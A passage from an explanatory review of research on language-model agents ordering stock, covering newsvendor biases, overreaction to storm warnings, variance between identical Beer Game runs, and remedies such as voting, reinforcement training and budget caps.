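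Liu, Chen and Zhong then put the formula in the prompt. In one version they also raised demand to between 901 and 1,200, so that no order in that range could make an overall loss. The best orders were 1,125 and 975, still 150 units apart. GPT-4o ordered 1,126 and 976. GPT-4 ordered 1,112 and 980, so the gap between its orders was now 88% of the correct size. LLaMA-8B ordered 1,002 and 1,001.

GPT-4o applied the formula almost perfectly, LLaMA-8B couldn't use it, and GPT-4 sometimes worked out the answer and then changed it, as when it calculated 225 but ordered 210 to reduce the risk of a surplus. With the original demand range, GPT-4's error on the low-profit product even grew by about one unit a round. The researchers' conclusion that the biases persist despite the formula is therefore broader than their figures support. They attribute the biases to the models' architecture, but this is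 a guess, because the experiments didn't examine the models' internals. Their "paradox of intelligence", the idea that GPT-4 did worse because it is more sophisticated, is also a guess. GPT-4 is older than GPT-4o, and other differences between them could explain the result.

### How far other tests agree

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, on the newsvendor game. Nine ordered too little of the high-profit product and too much of the low-profit one. On tasks with a single decision-maker, the models were on average closer to the best decision than people were.

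The same researchers also measured what share of the latest forecast error a forecaster uses to adjust the next forecast. In a stable market the right share was 0, and GPT-4's was 0.16, much better than people's 0.59. In a market where demand kept moving to new levels, the right share was 0.94, and GPT-4's was only 0.33, compared with 0.89 for people. GPT-4 adjusted its forecasts cautiously in both markets, which helped when demand was stable but hurt when it shifted.

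Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, covered a wider range of problems. Their five simulated environments are the newsvendor game, repeated ordering with random delivery times, the Beer Game, a central warehouse that supplies several small ones, and a network in which buyers can pay more for a faster supplier. To measure the pull to the centre, they used the formula

order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand)

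The value α measures how far a model's order is pulled from the best order (α = 0) toward average demand (α = 1). Above 1, the order is on the opposite side of the average from the best order. For a high-profit product, α was about 1 for GPT-4o, 0.7 for Qwen-2.5-72B, 0.4 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for DeepSeek-V3. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no pull toward the average. However, a model that orders a lot of everything would also do well on a high-profit product, so this result alone doesn't show that Gemini was weighing costs. In the Beer Game, Gemini had the worst bullwhip effect of the five models. GPT-4.1 had the lowest costs in the three environments other than the newsvendor and the Beer Game.

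Zhao and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, a prompt asking for slow, deliberate reasoning, cut Qwen's α from 0.70 to about 0.26. In Schweitzer and Cachon's game, that reduction would raise an order for the high-profit product from 173 to 206. The second let agents in the Beer Game see information about their partners. This cut Qwen's bullwhip ratios, which compare the order swings of neighbouring firms, from 14 to 4 in one case and from 23 to 11 in another. GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero, but only because the model began to imitate its partners, which would be a poor response to a real change in demand.

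Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, got the opposite result on the newsvendor game. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all placed close to the best order, round after round. GPT-4o had ordered 176 and 169 in Liu, Chen and Zhong's experiment, at the same temperature. The instructions differed, though. Feng and colleagues included worked examples of how to calculate profit, which may have directed the model to the cost of leftovers. If a few examples can remove the bias, firms can benefit from including them, but a firm that deploys a model without testing it won't know whether its own prompt removes the bias.

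In the same study, models also ordered less when told to avoid risk and more when told to seek it. But in *A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm*, agents with a risk-averse profile tended to hold as much stock as possible. A manager who writes "be careful" in a prompt may therefore get smaller orders, to avoid leftover stock, or larger ones, to avoid running out.

None of these newsvendor studies tested a model newer than mid-2025. A current reasoning model can probably derive the textbook formula, so the simple game may no longer expose its errors. A decision that involves delays, other companies and an uncertain warning is harder, and there is evidence on how current models handle one.

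### A true warning that raised costs

The supply chain in the typhoon experiment by Joo and colleagues (November 2026) runs from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer. The storm follows a fixed timetable:

- On day 11 all four companies receive a warning that the port has a 50% chance of closing.
- On day 15 an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%.
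- On day 16 the authority announces its decision.
- If the port closes, it does so from day 17 to day 19. It then releases at most 5 units a day, so the delayed cargo clears only by about day 31.

The warnings give accurate probabilities. The port closes in half of all cases, and in 70% of cases after the higher update. The 50% figure is also realistic, since Joo and colleagues found that port traffic fell sharply in 46% of 1,501 cases where a typhoon passed within 400 km of a port.

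A closure delays about 12 units, so the expected shortage at a 50% chance is 6. The best response the researchers found for a base-stock importer was to add half the expected shortage to its target, which lowered the chain's expected cost by only 6.3 over 1,000 demand sequences. Adding the full expected shortage barely changed the cost, and adding four times the expected shortage raised it by 111. When all four companies added the full amount, the cost rose by 63. An actual closure cost the chain 116 if nobody prepared for it. Overreacting to the warning could therefore raise the chain's cost by much more than the best response lowered it.

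The next table shows each chain's extra orders from day 11 to day 15 as a multiple of those in the base-stock chain, where the importer added the full expected shortage. The last two columns compare the same chain with and without warnings on ten demand sequences.

| Model | Extra orders, chance raised to 70% | Extra orders, chance lowered to 30% | Increase in expected cost | Sequences with a higher cost |
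|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 | 1.1 | 17 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 | 2.3 | 26 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 62 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 169 | 10 of 10 |

Only the increases for Opus and Sonnet are statistically significant (p = 0.002, the lowest value possible with ten sequences), although Sol also did significantly worse than the base-stock chain with the best response.

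The agents responded somewhat to the update. On average, all four chains ordered less after the chance fell to 30% than after it rose to 70%. But when the chance fell, the base-stock chain ordered 1.9 units less than normal to run down its extra stock, while Sol, Opus and Sonnet still ordered more than normal. They had already placed most of their extra orders under the 50% warning and couldn't cancel them.

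Accurate information never makes a perfect decision-maker worse off on average, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. An agent that reacts to every warning can end up worse off even when the information is accurate. When the port stayed open, the agents' supply chains paid to hold stock they didn't need, and these false alarms caused between 44% (Sonnet) and 90% (Sol) of the total loss.

The warning did not help even when it was correct, partly because agents stocked up at companies that don't buy through the port. When the chance of a closure rose to 70% and the port then closed, the warning raised the Opus chain's holding costs by 78 across all four companies and lowered its backlog costs by only 10.

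Sonnet ordered less extra stock than Opus but lost almost three times as much, because its orders came at the wrong time and used up the importer's stock. An order takes four days to arrive, so only orders the importer placed on days 11 and 12 could get through the port before it closed. Sonnet's chain placed 27% of its extra orders on those two days, compared with 51% for Terra's. Sonnet's wholesaler kept ordering more from the importer before and during the closure, when the importer could not replace the goods. The importer's backlog rose from 64 to 191 unit-days (a unit-day is one unit owed for one day).

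Joo and colleagues also estimated how much of its supply line each agent took into account, as Sterman had done for people. Terra's agents counted 69–90%, Opus's 52–84% and Sol's 47–80%, all well above the human average of 34%. Sonnet's counted at most 27%, and two of its agents ordered more when more was on the way. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) likewise found that language-model agents in a supply chain undercount goods in transit.

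This may explain how a warning leads to too many orders. The prompt repeats all earlier notices every day, so an agent that undercounts what it ordered yesterday because of the storm will order for the same storm again today. The program could calculate the inventory position and show it in the prompt, a simple remedy that Joo and colleagues suggest but haven't tested. They ran every model with one prompt wording and at low reasoning effort, so Opus and Sonnet might do better at a higher setting.

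### Chasing the latest demand

Buyers also make the mistake of raising an order after a busy day, even when one day's demand doesn't predict the next day's. In the newsvendor game by Liu, Chen and Zhong, after the largest misses, GPT-4o moved its order towards the last demand in 83–100% of rounds, while people did so in 17–38%. Zhao and colleagues found little of this demand chasing in their models, which also included GPT-4o. They measured the correlation between orders and the previous demand, whereas Liu, Chen and Zhong counted the direction of each change, so a change of one unit counted as much as a change of fifty. The results may differ because GPT-4o adjusted its orders often, but by amounts too small to matter much.

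Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, offer a theory of why such models might favor recent events. Language models are transformers, networks that give each earlier part of the input a weight when they produce the next token. In a simple version of the theory, each past day gets a score

score = relevance − r × days ago

and its weight is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all days. Han and colleagues prove that a larger r never reduces the weight of recent history. Suppose a record covers 30 equally relevant days. With r = 0, the last five days get 17% of the weight. With r = 0.1, they get 41%. That helps when demand has really changed and hurts when the last five days were merely unusual.

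Two more risks follow from the theory. The model may give too much weight to a few past events when the data leave out an event's cause, such as a coach party that emptied the shelves. And if a firm retrains a model on records that the model itself shaped, the model's choices can narrow over time, because the records contain no sales for products it never stocked.

Han and colleagues analysed systems that recommend products, not agents that place orders, and a full model has other parts that could weaken these effects. Their theory may explain demand chasing, but not why GPT-4 ordered the same amount at two very different costs. They advise monitoring concentration and drift over time instead of relying on good average performance. A shop could check every month how closely its agent's orders follow the previous week's sales, and whether the agent has stopped buying some products.

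### Tasks on which models are near-optimal

Models have also done very well on some tests of decision-making. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with 360 people on three psychology tasks. All five models beat people on a task in which players draw cards from four decks and have to discover which decks pay best in the long run. On another, in which players match cards by a hidden rule that changes without notice, four models beat people and DeepSeek-R1 equalled them.

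Both tasks offer a few options and give immediate feedback. An agent that orders stock has to choose a quantity, may not see the result for days, and still holds the excess from earlier mistakes. *Do LLM-based AI agents missteer accumulation processes like humans?* describes a pilot study with a task closer to ordering, in which players set the daily input to a production process for 25 days. ChatGPT agents did better than people, but both did poorly compared with a simple rule that accounts for how long goods spend in the process.

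In the remaining psychology task, players do choose how much to risk. A coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and players bet between 5% and 95% of their points on the colour of its box. The models nearly always picked the more likely colour. But o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their points whether the odds were 6 to 4 or 9 to 1, while people bet about 25% at the worst odds and raised their bets as the odds improved. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini bet less, but they also adjusted their bets less than people did.

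Li and colleagues define the optimal strategy as the one with the highest average score, which is to bet 95% every time. By that standard, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were nearly optimal. But at odds of 6 to 4, four bets in ten lose, and each loss leaves 5 of every 100 points. A shop that took risks this way could have a high average profit and still go bankrupt in most runs. The models' nearly constant bets also resemble the nearly constant orders in the newsvendor game.

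Better reasoning may not solve this. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models in four families and found no evidence that the reasoning models were less biased. Most of the models' errors ran in the opposite direction to people's, but an exception was anchoring, where a figure given earlier influences a later judgment. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found anchoring in all ten models it tested as search agents, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The effect was almost five times as large in Sol as in Fable. These tasks didn't involve ordering stock, so they show only that newer models can still anchor.

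### What would show that the bias has gone

If a model weighs costs correctly, its orders change with unit cost as much as the best orders do. To test this, researchers could offer the same product at ten or more unit costs and compare the model's orders with the best ones. When every level of demand was equally likely and the prompt left out the formula, GPT-4 and GPT-4o changed their orders by 5% of the correct amount, compared with 29% for people and close to 100% expected of an unbiased model. The test should use new prices and unfamiliar demand distributions, including skewed ones, since a model may have memorised the textbook example. The results should also hold when the prompt describes the same figures as losses instead of profits, or when demand was high over the last few days.

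Tests of warnings should vary the stated chance of a closure from perhaps 10% to 90%. Extra orders should rise with that chance and stop once enough stock is on the way, and companies that gain nothing from extra stock should not order any. Over many storms, the warnings should not raise the average cost. Checking this requires far more than ten demand sequences, because even the best base-stock response gained so little that the benefit was clear only over 1,000 sequences.

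GPT-6.1 Terra has come closest so far to weighing risk and cost correctly. Its extra orders matched the expected shortage, and its increase in cost could be due to chance. But Joo and colleagues set the cost of a backlog at twice the cost of holding stock in every test of the models. Terra's orders may therefore be about right at that ratio but wrong for a shop with thinner margins.

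## Why identical runs produce different orders, and what reduces the spread

Long and colleagues measured how much an agent's results vary between identical runs. They ran the Beer Game 30 times with each of three models, using the same customer demand, instructions and rules every time. Customers bought 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week for the remaining 21.

| Model | Mean cost | Worst cost | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
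|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 406 | 26% |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average, although the game was the same each time. Qwen's worst run cost less than the average run of either other model. An ordering formula would have a coefficient of variation of 0%, since it places the same orders whenever demand is the same. Student teams' costs varied more than the models', but each team had different people, whereas a manager who deploys one agent expects it to order consistently.

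Thirty runs also provide little evidence about rare disasters. A failure that occurs in one run in 50 has a better than even chance of not appearing in 30.

A small spread isn't enough to make an agent useful. In the 20-week version of the game, GPT-4o mini had a coefficient of variation of only 13%, but its average cost was more than twice that of the student teams. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for web research and customer service tasks. It tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, running every task five times, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The paper scores consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that always fails scores the maximum of 1 and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36.

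The spread in the Beer Game has three possible explanations. The model's replies could vary randomly, in which case averaging several replies should help. The model could have a poor ordering policy that turns small differences into large ones, in which case it needs a better policy. Or the supply chain could cause the spread, because each company's order becomes the next company's demand.

### How the spread grows along the chain

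To measure the agent bullwhip, the growth of differences between repeated runs, Long and colleagues take one week of the game, look at what a company ordered in that week in each of the 30 runs, and calculate

variance of the company's order across runs ÷ variance of its customer's order across runs

A ratio above 1 means the runs disagree more at this company than at the one it supplies. Suppose the retailer's orders have a variance of 1 across runs, so they typically differ by about one case. If each stage triples the variance, it is 3 at the wholesaler, 9 at the distributor and 27 at the factory. The factory's orders typically differ by about five cases.

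A formula can cause the ordinary bullwhip effect, which happens within a single run, but not an agent bullwhip.

In Qwen's 30 runs, the retailer's orders barely differed, while the factory's differed most. The spread at each company also grew over time, which Long and colleagues count as a second form of agent bullwhip. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 2,142 over 20 weeks and 3,927 over 25, so the last five weeks cost nearly as much as the first 20. The 20- and 25-week figures come from separate sets of runs, but Llama's costs nearly doubled as well, and Qwen's more than doubled. An agent could therefore perform much better in a three-month trial than in the fourth month.

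To explain the growth, Long and colleagues analysed a simplified chain in which every company follows an order-up-to rule. Each company forecasts demand from the orders it receives, and its target is the forecast multiplied by θ, usually the lead time plus one. After each new order, it moves its forecast a fraction λ of the way towards that order. It also makes a random error when it sets the target, which stands for the unpredictability of a language model. At each stage, the variance that comes from downstream grows by a factor of at least

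1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

With a four-week lead time, θ is 5. If the company ignores the latest order when it forecasts (λ = 0), the factor is 1 and the variance doesn't grow. The factor is about 2.3 at λ = 0.1 and about 4.1 at λ = 0.2. The tripling in the example above corresponds to λ ≈ 0.14, which most planners would consider cautious.

Each company also adds errors of its own. If it sets its target one case too high this week and corrects it next week, it orders one case too many this week and one too few the next. A target error with a variance of 1 therefore gives its orders a variance of 2. With a factor of 3, the variance of orders is 2 at the retailer and at least 8, 26 and 80 at the next three companies. With fixed targets, it is only 2, 4, 6 and 8.

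In this model, all three explanations are partly right. Noise starts the differences, the ordering policy sets the factor that multiplies them, and the supply chain applies that factor again at every stage. The policy is the easiest to change, because a firm can rarely remove the noise from a rented language model or shorten its supply chain.

Real agents don't follow this rule, and in the simplified chain companies can even place negative orders. But the same factor applies to changes in customer demand, so tests of the ordinary bullwhip effect offer a rough check. In the typhoon study by Joo and colleagues, an order-up-to rule with fixed targets passed demand on almost unchanged, with order variance only 1.06 to 1.19 times that of customer demand, even at the factory. A rule that imitates human players reached 3.76 times there. In *MANGO Arena*, the base-stock rule amplified the variance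 about 6 times at the retailer and 41 times at the far end of the chain, and language-model retailers amplified it 7 to 25 times. A firm that wants stable orders should therefore check how strongly its agent reacts to the latest order, as well as how random its replies are.

### Demand or decisions?

Across different demand sequences, the variance of an order has two parts:

total variance = variance from demand + variance from the agents' decisions

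Suppose an agent playing a wholesaler runs twice on each of two demand sequences. In a given week, it orders 6 and 10 cases in the two runs of the first sequence, and 14 and 18 in the two runs of the second. The averages for the two sequences are 8 and 16, and the variance between these averages is 16. Within each sequence, the two orders have a variance of 4. The variance of all four orders is 20, the sum of the two parts.

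Better forecasts and shared sales data mainly reduce the spread in orders that comes from demand. They can't remove the variation that the agents themselves add, which Long and colleagues call the decision bullwhip when it grows along the supply chain.

Long and colleagues used the same demand sequence in all 30 runs of their main experiment, so all the spread came from the agents' decisions. But demand jumped once, in week 5, and the agents might have differed only in how they handled that jump. They therefore repeated the game with customers buying exactly 4 cases every week. The orders still differed between runs, slightly at the retailer and much more upstream.

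The result shows that agents can diverge without a surprise. It doesn't show how much of the variance in a real business would come from decisions, because measuring that would require many demand sequences, each repeated many times. Long and colleagues argue from their mathematical model that decisions could matter more than demand when forecasts change slowly. The test also can't separate the effect of a poor policy from the effect of the chain, since all four companies still traded with one another.

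An older experiment with people shows how to separate them. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues ran the Beer Game with students in 2003 and told everyone that customers would buy 4 cases every week. The students passed a quiz on the rules, and the chain began in balance, so each player only had to order 4 cases every week. None of the ten teams stayed close to that. Even after the researchers excluded two extreme teams, factory orders peaked at an average of 215 cases. Some players said afterwards that they knew 4 was best but built up extra stock because they didn't trust their teammates to order it.

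The researchers then changed one thing at a time. When they told everybody the best ordering rule, the median standard deviation of orders fell from 15.7 to 5.4. When a computer played the other three positions perfectly, the remaining person's orders had a median standard deviation of 1.7, compared with 3.9 for retailers in the original game. Unpredictable partners therefore caused part of the variation. But a perfect player's orders would have had a standard deviation of zero, and most players paid little attention to goods on order, even after hearing that the rule included them.

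Researchers could do the same with a language model by having one agent play 30 times while a formula runs the other three companies. If the agent's orders still differed widely between runs, the chain could not be the main cause. Language models' orders may also vary less than people's to begin with. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, teams of agents showed the bullwhip effect, but their order variance was much lower than that of human teams in earlier studies.

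### Why voting did not help

Outcomes still differed between runs when Rabanser and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, setting the temperature to zero, on every model that allowed it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that variation from hardware and software significantly affects token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but has a negligible effect on those close to 0 or 1.

Even a system that always gave the same reply to the same input wouldn't solve the problem. The firm would repeat the same one of the 30 runs every time, possibly the one that cost 2,847, and a slightly different week of sales could still lead the agent to order differently.

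Another common remedy is to ask the model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues did this for every order, with 10 replies and then with 100. The spread between runs remained large, and extreme orders still occurred. Taking the median reply gave similar results.

They conclude that the instability comes from a poor ordering policy rather than incidental randomness. Whether that follows depends on how much randomness a majority vote can remove. Suppose an agent is choosing between ordering zero cases and ordering 18. If it chooses zero 60% of the time, a vote over 100 replies picks zero about 97% of the time, and most of the randomness disappears. If it chooses zero only 51% of the time, the vote still picks 18 about four times in ten.

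Some agents do seem to often have to choose between ordering nothing and ordering a lot. One retailer agent in *MANGO Arena* ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units in successive periods, although no fixed cost per order justified such bursts. When an agent has to make this choice, neither the most frequent reply nor the median is a compromise between a large order and none.

Long and colleagues also suggest that a vote leaves some noise behind, which the chain then amplifies. This can't be the whole explanation, because in their model the variance at the factory is proportional to the variance of the agents' errors. A vote that cut the errors' variance to a tenth would also cut the factory's variance to a tenth, however long the chain was.

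That leaves two likely explanations. The vote may have done little to reduce the variation in individual orders, because the model was often close to undecided. Or the agents' policy may be so unstable that even a tiny difference eventually grows large, until limits such as empty shelves stop it growing further. Less noise would then only delay the divergence. Croson and colleagues cite simulations in which players following a fixed rule produce chaotic orders when they ignore goods on order and correct shortages aggressively. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by showing an agent the same situation hundreds of times and measuring how much a vote reduces the variation in its order.

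Both explanations involve the policy, so Long and colleagues are probably right that averaging replies is the wrong remedy. But the vote's failure is not direct evidence that their agents lack a stable policy.

Voting also fails when the most frequent answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting made small models less accurate on most of the problems in a hard science test. Reasoning can make errors more uniform. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared the wrong answers that two larger Qwen3 models gave with reasoning mode on and off. The chance that two wrong answers were identical was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 30% to 49% on one set of maths problems.

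This helps explain why a vote might not produce better orders. It doesn't explain the spread between runs, because a model that keeps making the same mistake should vary less from run to run.

### Training on simulated games

If the spread comes from the model's policy, training should reduce it. Long and colleagues post-trained Qwen-3 4B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which trains a model on comparisons between its own attempts.

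In each round of training, copies of the model run all four companies through a group of complete simulated games. The games turn out differently, partly because the model chooses its orders at random according to its own probabilities. In the version that worked best, each order's score depends on the costs that the company incurs from that week until the end of the game. This matters because an order placed in week 6 may cause no cost until week 10. The program then compares the score with those of the same company in the same week of the other games:

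advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the wholesaler's costs from week 6 onwards are 300, 400, 500 and 600 in four games. Lower costs give a higher score, so the advantages of its week-6 orders are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. The update makes orders with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original version. A poor order in week 6 can still have a positive advantage because of good orders in week 12, but these errors should average out over many games.

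Over 30 runs of the standard game, training cut Qwen's average cost from 1,585 to 952, its coefficient of variation from 26% to 13% and its highest cost from 2,847 to 1,353. After training, no company ordered 100 cases or more in a week. That is a loose limit when customers buy 8, but the untrained agents had placed many more extreme orders.

Long and colleagues take this as evidence that the instability came from a lack of specialised training. The lower average cost shows that the policy improved, but the narrower spread is harder to interpret. Reinforcement learning can also make a model choose the same options more consistently, which would make runs more similar even if the choices were no better. Althoubi cites research in which a related kind of training reduced the variety of reasoning that a model explores.

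A further experiment suggests that decisiveness isn't enough. Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each company, using only that company's costs. The spread narrowed slightly, but extreme orders remained and the average cost was higher than without any training.

The paper attributes the difference to shared information about costs, and says the better method needs cost data from the whole chain. But its main results also come from scoring each company on its own costs, and scoring every company on the chain's total cost worked less well. As the paper describes the two methods, shared cost information therefore can't explain the gap. The remaining difference is that one model learned from the experience of all four companies, and every company traded with copies of that model. Independent firms might find this even harder to arrange than sharing cost data, since a retailer and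 its suppliers would all have to train and use the same model.

Little is known about whether the trained policy works elsewhere. In each training game, weekly demand varied randomly around a fixed average. Across games, the averages ranged from 5 to 20 cases for one type of demand and from 8 to 20 for the other. Demand in the test starts at 4 cases, below both ranges, and then jumps to 8. It is encouraging that the policy worked despite a demand level and a sudden change that its training games didn't include.

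But the test is easy, because demand never changes again after the jump. It doesn't show how the model would handle seasonal products, a longer lead time, a lost shipment or a different ratio of backlog cost to holding cost. The comparison also doesn't include an ordering formula, so it's unclear whether 952 is a good result. Before using a trained model, a firm would need to test it on sales patterns absent from its training data, including some in which demand falls. A model trained on steady demand may keep ordering too much for weeks after a decline begins.

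Training can also start from established ordering methods. *ORPR* (2025) first trains a replenishment model with guidance from operations research, then refines it in a simulator that measures stock turnover and lost sales. The first stage gives the model a reasonable policy before simulator training begins.

### What a budget cap achieved

A firm that rents a model such as GPT-5 mini usually can't train it in this way, but it can limit what the agent spends. Long and colleagues capped spending at twice total customer demand. In the 20-week game, Llama 4 Maverick's average costs fell by 41% under the cap, GPT-4o mini's by 39% and GPT-5 mini's by 25%, but Qwen's fell by only 3%. Llama's coefficient of variation fell from 46% to 37%.

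The cap reduced Qwen's costs much more in the 25-week game, probably because untrained agents had more time to go wrong. In the next table, the mean and worst costs with the cap are estimates calculated from the percentage reductions that Long and colleagues report.

| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks | Mean cost | Coefficient of variation | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Untrained, with a budget cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
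| Trained across the chain | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The standard deviation falls from 406 to about 150 with the cap and about 125 with training. The cap alone gives roughly nine-tenths of the improvement in stability that training gives, and a little over half of the saving. Adding the cap to the trained model brings only small further gains.

These results depend on a well-chosen limit, and Long and colleagues could set theirs knowing total demand in advance, which a real firm can't. Total demand in the 25-week game is 184 cases, so if the limit is counted in cases, an agent can order twice that, or 368. A firm that expected customers to keep buying 4 cases a week would have predicted a total of 100 and set the limit at 200, just enough for the actual demand of 184. If demand had jumped to 12 cases a week instead of 8, the total would have been 268, and the limit would have stopped the firm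 from restocking before the end of the game.

A total budget is also a crude way to prevent panic ordering. An agent can still order 200 cases in one week, and the budget restricts it only later, when it may need to order again. The prompt template includes a field for budget information, so the agents may also have ordered less because the prompt mentioned the limit. A test that applied the cap without mentioning it in the prompt would show how much of the benefit came from the limit itself.

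### When a large order is right

A correct order can sometimes look like an overreaction. Suppose a shop with a four-week lead time sells 4 cases a week and keeps a target inventory position of 20, enough for five weeks. Demand then rises permanently to 8 cases a week, which raises the target to 40. After the first week of higher sales, the shop's inventory position is 12, so it should order 28 cases, seven times its usual amount. After that, it should order 8 a week.

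With a limit of 16 cases on any single order, the shop would order the same 44 cases over three weeks, but as 16, 16 and 12 instead of 28, 8 and 8. The limit delays part of the stock by a week or two, which may cause some backlog, but the supplier sees a smaller jump in orders. A limit on single orders is safer than a total budget when demand might rise, because the shop can continue to restock. A firm could also send orders above the limit to a person for approval, so a buyer who knows about a new contract could allow all 28 at once.

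However, such a limit would miss much of the over-ordering in the typhoon test. During the five days of warnings, the importer run by Claude Opus 5.5 ordered 15.5 more units than usual when the chance of closure rose to 70%, or about 3 extra units a day on top of a normal order of about 4. Customers sometimes buy 8 units in a day, so a limit loose enough for ordinary busy days would rarely have stopped the extra orders.

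A limit on the inventory position would work better here because the inventory position includes all the extra orders still on the way. The best response Joo and colleagues found raised the importer's target from 20 to at most about 24. In eight other settings, including a slower port recovery and a higher backlog cost, the best increase was always a quarter or half of the expected shortage. A ceiling of 26 would have allowed the best response in the main test and blocked most larger reactions.

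To set such a ceiling well and keep it up to date, a firm has to estimate the same figures that a base-stock policy uses. Once it has those estimates, it could use that policy to place routine orders and ask the agent only about exceptions.

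## How far the test results can be trusted

The spread between identical runs also makes the tests less reliable, because a model can look good or bad depending on which runs the researchers happened to record. A sound test of an ordering agent needs a strong baseline with the same information, enough runs to separate skill from luck, and a report of the worst results as well as the average. If the test uses a simulator, the researchers need to check the simulator against real data. Sara Amar's *MANGO Arena* is only a small pilot, but it reports in full what went wrong.

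### Missing orders and changed results

Four agents running the same model play a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier for 12 periods. Customers want 12 units a period, give or take 3. An order normally takes three periods to arrive, and unfilled demand is lost. No company may order more than one truckload of 60 units or spend cash it doesn't have. Amar tested three small models on three demand sequences, with and without a fire that stops the supplier's production for three periods.

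In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 288 calls and 8 of GPT-6 Luna's produced no usable answer. The program treated each failure as an order of zero and logged it as a broken rule. A company that orders nothing in one period usually has to order more in the next, so the failures also made the orders look more erratic. Real violations were rare. In the final results, the program blocked one order from each of these two models.

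Luna's calls had exceeded an account limit of 20 requests a minute, and they went through once Amar slowed them down. DeepSeek's replies had hit the token limit. With the limit tripled to 12,000 tokens, DeepSeek still failed seven times because it used them all on hidden reasoning and never wrote an order. These failures don't show how well the model judges stock, but each would leave a firm without an order that day. At that rate, a shop that orders daily would miss about nine orders a year. Amar recommends reporting the number of failed calls separately.

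Amar then ran Luna again with the same prompts, settings and demand. In the games with a fire, no call failed in either run, so only the model's randomness could explain any difference between them. For one demand sequence, the supplier's bullwhip ratio (the variance of its orders divided by the variance of customer demand) was 8 in the first run and 134 in the second. For another, the factory's ratio rose from 7 to 113. The retailer's ratios changed by no more than 35%, which is consistent with the supply chain amplifying small early differences.

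The reruns also changed the apparent effect of the fire. In the first round, the factory's average ratio was 64 without a fire and 60 with one, although some of the games without a fire included failed calls. In the second round, the fire raised the ratio from 17 to 99. In both rounds, however, DeepSeek amplified demand more than a textbook rule did at every company. The whole pilot cost less than $1 in model fees, so running thirty demand sequences instead of three would have cost under $10.

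### Which rule to compare with

Amar compared the models with two scripted policies. Pass-through orders exactly what the company's customer has just ordered. Base-stock is an order-up-to rule with 12 units of safety stock, and it updates its demand forecast every period, giving the latest order a weight of 20%. These are the average bullwhip ratios without a fire:

| Ordering policy | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier |
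|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Base-stock | 5.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 40.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 13.1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 130.4 |

Luna looks fairly steady at the factory and the supplier when compared with base-stock, but its orders vary 13 to 19 times as much as pass-through orders at every company. The textbook base-stock rule does so badly because it keeps revising its forecast. Average demand never changes in this game, so every revision is a response to chance. The base-stock rule in the typhoon study kept its targets fixed and amplified demand by at most 1.19 times. A claim that a model beats a base-stock policy therefore means little unless the researchers explain how they set the policy.

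Pass-through would be a poor benchmark in a less steady market. If demand rose permanently by 4 units a period, the retailer would use up 12 units of stock before the larger deliveries arrived, and pass-through would never replace that stock.

The agent and the rule should also have the same information. In *MANGO Arena*, the retailer's agent receives a forecast range for the next period, but the base-stock rule, as Amar describes it, does not use it. The AutoVend comparison is fairer in this respect because Shi and colleagues let the rule use only information available to the agents. Researchers should also tune the rule as carefully as the agent's prompt, using demand data that is not part of the test.

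Even a count of broken rules should be compared with a baseline. In the games with a fire, the base-stock script attempted seven forbidden orders a game and the pass-through script three, while the models averaged between 0.3 and 1.3. Both scripts kept ordering production at the burnt-out plant. After the fire, base-stock also ordered more than a truckload at a time to reach its target.

### How many runs are enough

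Long and colleagues measured a coefficient of variation of 45% for GPT-5 mini in the Beer Game. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs:

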